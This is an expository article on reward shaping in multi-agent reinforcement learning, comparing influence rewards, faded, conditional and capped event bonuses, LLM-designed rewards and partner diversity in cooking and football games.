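Sheng and Paleja tested their complete system with 30 people, who played alone or in pairs with one trained agent. The agent scored significantly higher than MEP and GAMMA, two methods that train agents to handle a variety of partners, in two-player Pipeline (251.4 points against 217.0 for MEP and 173.7 for GAMMA) and three-player Forced Coordination (479.1 against 435.1 and 423.0). It had no significant advantage in the other four combinations of kitchen and team size. Because the trials tested the whole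 system, they do not show how much the steering reward contributed.

### Scores in other kitchens

Sheng and Paleja also tested influence shaping without steering in 14 combinations of kitchen and team size. It raised MAPPO's average score in all 14, which would be very unlikely if it had no effect. It raised HAPPO's average in 12. Some of the gains were tiny, such as 1.8 points for MAPPO in the two-cook version of Coordination Ring.

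The next table shows the results for three cooks, averaged over 12 seeds. In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself.

| Kitchen | MAPPO alone | MAPPO with influence shaping | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 105.1 | 155.5 | 119.1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 176.7 | 195.6 | 188.3 |
| Forced Coordination | 283.9 | 330.7 | 322.1 |
| Open Room | 318.7 | 344.6 | 379.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 206.6 | 213.5 | 262.5 |
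| Cramped Room | 388.1 | 432.0 | 504.3 |

The gains in Pipeline and Forced Coordination are both more than three times their standard errors. But in the last three kitchens, plain self-play did better than influence shaping with either algorithm. In Coordination Ring, it beat the MAPPO teams by 49 points, a gap much too large to be due to chance. Where cooks can do more of the work independently, a different way of training them may help more than an extra reward.

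The method succeeds most clearly in Pipeline, but mainly with three cooks. Influence shaping raised MAPPO's average from 191.2 to 222.7 with two cooks and from 97.8 to 112.0 with four, but both gains are only about 1.5 times their standard errors. HAPPO's gain with three cooks, from 121.3 to 136.6, is similarly uncertain. Even the best average in three-cook Pipeline is less than half the hand-written strategy's score of roughly 328 points.

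That result also depends on the length of the window. In three-cook Pipeline, lengthening it from one step to four raised the average by 31.7%, but lengthening it to seven then lowered the average by 32.1%. If the four-step teams are the ones in the table, the averages were about 118 with one step and 106 with seven, so the seven-step reward was no better than MAPPO alone. In Asymmetric Advantages, the same changes raised the average by 9.1% and then lowered it by 6.7%, so the one-step and seven-step averages were only a few points above MAPPO alone.

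Sheng and Paleja explain that a teammate often needs more than one step to walk over and respond, but a long window counts many responses that would have happened anyway. MAGIC's results show the same pattern. Its average win rate on the three StarCraft maps rose from 82.5% with one step of lookahead to 88.8% with three, then fell to 68.2% with ten, below the 75.6% for plain MAPPO. At ten steps, the model no longer distinguished actions with large effects from actions with small ones, so the agents were rewarded mostly for noise.

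The handoff bonus was probably much larger than the influence reward, so its poor results do not show whether influence is the better thing to reward. A fairer test would use a bonus of about 0.02 points per handoff, so that a team making 100 handoffs would earn 2 points, about as much as influence shaping usually adds in an episode. Sheng and Paleja do not report such a test.

### A test in football

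Sheng and Paleja also tried influence shaping in Google Research Football, where three trained attackers faced three defenders and a goalkeeper. After 30 million training steps, the MAPPO team scored one goal in ten episodes, and the team with influence shaping scored seven. Passes rose from 6.3% to 9.0% of actions with the ball, and the time the team held the ball without passing fell by 43%.

A gap of one goal to seven would be unusual if both teams were equally good. But Sheng and Paleja call the test preliminary and report no repeats with other training seeds, so one team may have had a luckier training run. The increase in passing fits the idea that influence shaping encourages teamwork, but the seven goals are more useful evidence because agents can pass repeatedly without getting closer to scoring.

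## Can event bonuses be made safer?

Designers can make event bonuses safer, but only against particular failures. In long tasks, teams often learn nothing without these bonuses, so designers tend to modify them rather than replace them with potential-based shaping. They can fade a bonus out during training, restrict when an event earns it, limit how often agents can receive it, or choose between bonuses by the task return they produce.

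### Fading the bonus out

To fade a bonus, a designer multiplies it by a weight that falls during training, usually to zero. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, do this in Burrito, a cooking game in which each cook sees only the squares nearby. At step $t$, cook $i$ receives

$$r_i^t = r_{\text{task}}^t + \eta_t\, r_{\text{bonus},i}^t,$$

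where the weight $\eta_t$ falls towards zero. The cooks split each delivery reward equally, but each earns bonuses only for its own actions. Late in training, deliveries provide almost all of the reward.

Fading corrects a bonus that is too large, but it takes time. Suppose the example kitchen starts with a bonus of 5 points per handoff, which falls evenly to zero over 10 million steps. The loop earns more than even perfect cooking until the bonus drops to 2.86, at about 4.3 million steps. After that, trying to cook earns more than the loop only if the team succeeds often enough. The threshold is 70% of the time at 6 million steps, when the bonus is 2, and 35% at 8 million, when it is 1.

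Fading the bonuses removes the incentive to keep passing the onion, but it may come too late, because a stuck team gradually stops trying anything else. Once the bonus weight reaches zero, neither passing the onion nor a failed attempt at a soup earns anything, so training doesn't favour cooking until the team happens to deliver a soup. If the algorithm also encourages varied actions, the cooks may drift back towards random behaviour, which is roughly where a team without bonuses starts.

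*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) compared faded bonuses with no bonuses, using MEP and a similar method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP). The table gives the average task return with unfamiliar partners over three seeds.

| Kitchen | HSP, no bonuses | HSP, faded bonuses | MEP, no bonuses | MEP, faded bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 10.2 | 41.1 | 4.6 | 40.3 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | −1.9 | 29.4 | 5.6 | 16.6 |
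| Counter Circuit | 8.3 | 21.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Bothway Coordination | 41.8 | 55.0 | 13.1 | 22.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 130.9 | 134.0 | 133.5 | 127.4 |

The bonuses helped a lot in Coordination Ring but made little difference in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone. In Bothway Coordination, they also seem to have made HSP more reliable, since the standard deviation fell from 37.0 to 3.6. The comparison shows that bonuses can help agents that later face the task without them. It has no group with constant bonuses, so it can't show whether fading the bonuses works better than leaving them on.

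The fading schedule determines how long a team trains on the task reward alone. Yu and colleagues, who developed HSP, let the bonus weight reach zero only at the end of training. In one kitchen, Distant Tomato, they lowered it only to 0.5, so a useful tomato pickup still earned 5 points at the end of training. A team in that kitchen never trains on the task reward alone, so fading cannot rule out farming the bonus.

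### Paying only for useful events

A condition on the event can block a known exploit from the start of training. Yu and colleagues classify each ingredient a cook adds by what the pot can still become. Suppose the kitchen has orders for three onions and for three tomatoes, and a cook fills a pot in this order:

| Already in the pot | Cook adds | Result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Onion | Onion soup is still possible | Valid and optimal |
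| One onion | Tomato | No order is possible any more | Catastrophic |
| One onion, one tomato | Onion | The pot was already ruined | Useless |

A plain bonus of 3 points per ingredient would give 9 points for this ruined soup. In their onion-only kitchens, Yu and colleagues give the 3 points only for an optimal placement, which they define as one that does not lower the highest order reward still possible from the pot. Read literally, that definition also counts the useless onion as optimal, because the pot's highest possible reward is zero both before and after the onion is added. A designer who borrows the condition should therefore also require the placement to be valid.

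A designer could put a similar condition on the handoff bonus and give it only the first time each onion crosses the counter. Passing one onion back and forth would then earn only one bonus. The cooks could still collect bonuses by passing new onions, but if each counter square holds only one object, they will eventually run out of space. The software would have to track individual onions.

Conditions work best against exploits that the designer has already thought of. Agents get the standard dish bonus only when a soup needs a dish, but this condition did not stop Urgun and Gungor's teams from serving one-onion soups, because those soups need dishes too.

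### Capping the total

A cap on event bonuses limits the damage from an exploit even when the designer has not foreseen it. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) divides the opponents' half into ten regions by distance from the goal. A team earns 0.1 points the first time in an episode that it has the ball in each region, and 1 point for a goal. When it scores, it also receives the bonuses for any regions it has missed, so it loses no bonuses by shooting from a distance.

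A team that carries the ball around near the goal without scoring can earn at most 1 point, and running back and forth between two regions earns at most 0.2. A team that scores once and concedes nothing earns 2 points, whichever regions it passed through.

The capped bonus can still change which policy is best. Suppose a player has collected half of the region bonuses and has a 30% chance of scoring with an immediate shot. Running on would secure the other half but reduce the chance of a goal to 10%. If the attack ends after the shot in either case, the average further rewards are

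$$\text{shoot now: } 0.3 \times (1 + 0.5) = 0.45, \qquad \text{run on: } 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.6.$$

An agent that keeps running earns more reward in training but scores a third as often. This matters less in a full match of 3,000 steps, because the bonuses soon run out and then only goals earn reward.

Kurach and colleagues tested the bonus with three learning algorithms and five seeds per setting. Against the hardest computer-controlled opponent, an agent needed both the bonus and 500 million training steps to score more goals than it conceded. The bonus greatly sped up learning with PPO and IMPALA, which adjust a policy directly, but made little difference to Ape-X DQN, which learns the value of each action. By default, the agent controlled one player at a time while built-in software controlled the rest of the team, so these results provide little evidence about coordination between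 learners. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the bonus in a drill where one attacker tries to get past defenders and a goalkeeper.

In a kitchen, where the team repeats the task, a cap per soup makes more sense than a cap per episode. The designer could reward the first three handoffs and then give no more bonuses until the team delivers a valid soup. At a bonus of 5, an endless exchange would earn 15 points in an episode instead of 500, while a skilled team would still earn its full 350. To learn this easily, the cooks would need to see how many bonuses remain. Otherwise the same handoff would sometimes earn 5 points and sometimes nothing, for no reason they could observe.

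### Choosing a bonus by its results

A designer can also train teams with several different bonuses and keep the bonus that leads to the highest task return. A team that repeats an event just to collect its bonus will score badly on this measure, even if nobody has worked out what it is doing.

GARDEN, which Urgun published in October 2026, automates this search. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes a single reward program for three kitchens, and Urgun then uses the program unchanged to train teams in two others. The model can read the game's source code, study recordings and training records, write its own analysis programs and order up to two trial training runs per candidate. It produced six candidates over three rounds. A fixed rule picks the one with the highest average improvement over the standard bonuses:

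$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3} \frac{J_m - J_m^{\text{standard}}}{J_m^{\text{standard}}}.$$

Here $J_m$ is the task return in kitchen $m$ with the candidate reward. If the standard return is below 1, the rule uses the plain difference instead. If a candidate raises the return by 30% in one kitchen and 10% in another but lowers it by 10% in the third, it scores 0.10. The model's own evaluation of its rewards does not affect the score.

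The model can find problems that a training curve would not reveal. In the Bottleneck kitchen, it found that one of the two pots was empty throughout all eight recorded episodes. It then wrote a reward that took account of what the kitchen needed and shared some of the credit between the cooks. The new team used both pots, and average deliveries in the recordings rose from nine to twelve. Urgun also tried GARDEN on SMAX, a set of simulated battles. A team trained with an early draft of the reward won only 22 of 256 battles. After studying missed chances to fire, the model removed the penalties for individual losses, among other changes, and the next team won 238.

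Urgun tested the selected rewards on ten new seeds. Task return was 58.2% higher than with the standard bonuses in Forced Coordination and 52.5% higher in Counter Circuit. Both gains are more than three times their standard errors. In two unseen battles, the win rate rose from 27.3% to 96.1% in one and from 74.6% to 83.6% in the other.

The kitchen results are less impressive than they look because the standard bonuses were at a disadvantage. Urgun kept them constant and gave each one only to the cook who acted. The software's reference settings gradually reduce the bonuses, and in Urgun and Gungor's experiments, sharing the same bonuses between the cooks had raised the score in Forced Coordination from 0.4 to 65.6. A fairer test would compare GARDEN's reward with bonuses that are shared and gradually reduced.

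### What a few seeds can miss

Urgun's search could easily have chosen an unreliable reward because it used only one training seed per candidate in each kitchen. Suppose one reward always leads to a score of 100, while another leads to 120 in three-quarters of runs and zero in the rest, for an expected score of 90. With one run in each of three kitchens, the unreliable reward has the higher measured average whenever all three runs succeed, which happens 42% of the time. With ten runs per kitchen, that would happen only about 10% of the time.

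Choosing the reward with the highest score also exaggerates how good that reward is. If six rewards are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 30 points, the highest three-kitchen average will be about 22 points too high. Urgun's final results avoid this because they come from new seeds and new kitchens. They show that the chosen reward works well, but not that it was the best of the six or that a second search would find one as good.

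Running more seeds would not reveal anything that task return doesn't measure. Two teams can deliver the same number of soups with quite different habits, and the difference appears only when their members work with new partners.

### Bonuses and unfamiliar partners

A cook trained with a large dish bonus may always fetch the dishes, while one trained without it may wait for its partner to fetch them. Each can do well in its own team, but two cooks that wait will deliver nothing if they are paired.

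Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained ten pairs of cooks in each kitchen. Each cook had its own random weights for events such as picking up a dish or putting an item on a counter. Ni and colleagues then swapped partners and compared the scores:

$$\text{fit} = \frac{\text{scores of the two mixed pairs, added together}}{\text{scores of the two original pairs, added together}}.$$

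If two pairs score 200 each and drop to 80 after the swap, their fit is 0.4. In the Large Room kitchen, the ten pairs fell into three groups whose members worked better with each other than with outsiders. The random weights may explain only part of the mismatch, because the pairs also had different seeds, which can produce incompatible habits even when the rewards are identical.

Yu and colleagues use random event weights deliberately, to imitate people with preferences of their own. In HSP, a practice partner might earn 10 points for every onion it picks up, lose 10 for every delivery and get nothing for completing an order, so it would learn to farm onion pickups. They trained 36 such partners, kept the 18 whose behaviour differed most, and added 18 that had trained on the game's own reward. The final agent learned to earn task reward with all of these partners.

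This worked very well in Distant Tomato, where onion soup is quicker to make but a partner may insist on tomatoes. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the HSP agent averaged 277.9 points. Agents from three other methods, whose practice partners had pursued the game's reward, averaged between 15.6 and 23.3. They tended to ruin the soup by adding onions to the tomatoes. In games with human volunteers, only the HSP agent correctly added a tomato to a pot that already held some. The advantage was much smaller in simpler kitchens, and Wang and colleagues found that HSP agents earned only 23% to 63% of what a partner's best-matched teammate would earn.

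In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell and colleagues also varied the bonuses of the agents they trained. They chose ten sets of bonuses, trained one agent with each, and let the ten agents vote on every action. The comparison group also had ten voters, but all trained with the same bonuses. The table gives the average task reward with partners whose bonuses the voters did not know.

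| Kitchen | Same bonuses | Random bonuses | Evenly spread bonuses | Bonuses chosen by a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 67.4 | 85.6 | 131.4 | 123.2 |
| Random0_Medium | 36.2 | 49.3 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Unident_S | 35.8 | 54.2 | 69.7 | 78.5 |

The values in the last two columns are 62.2% to 119.2% higher than those in the first, while purely random bonuses gained 27.0% to 51.4%. HSP scored only 14.8 to 26.8, but it used a single agent, compared with ten that voted. A single agent from the comparison group's method scored about as low, at 15.0 to 22.5.

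Part of the gain from the network's bonuses probably came from their size rather than their variety. The network had learned from 41 earlier training runs which bonuses lead to high task rewards, and its sets were the least varied of all. Its average bonuses for onions, dishes and soups were all above 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice those in the random sets. Its agents still did about as well as those with evenly spread bonuses.
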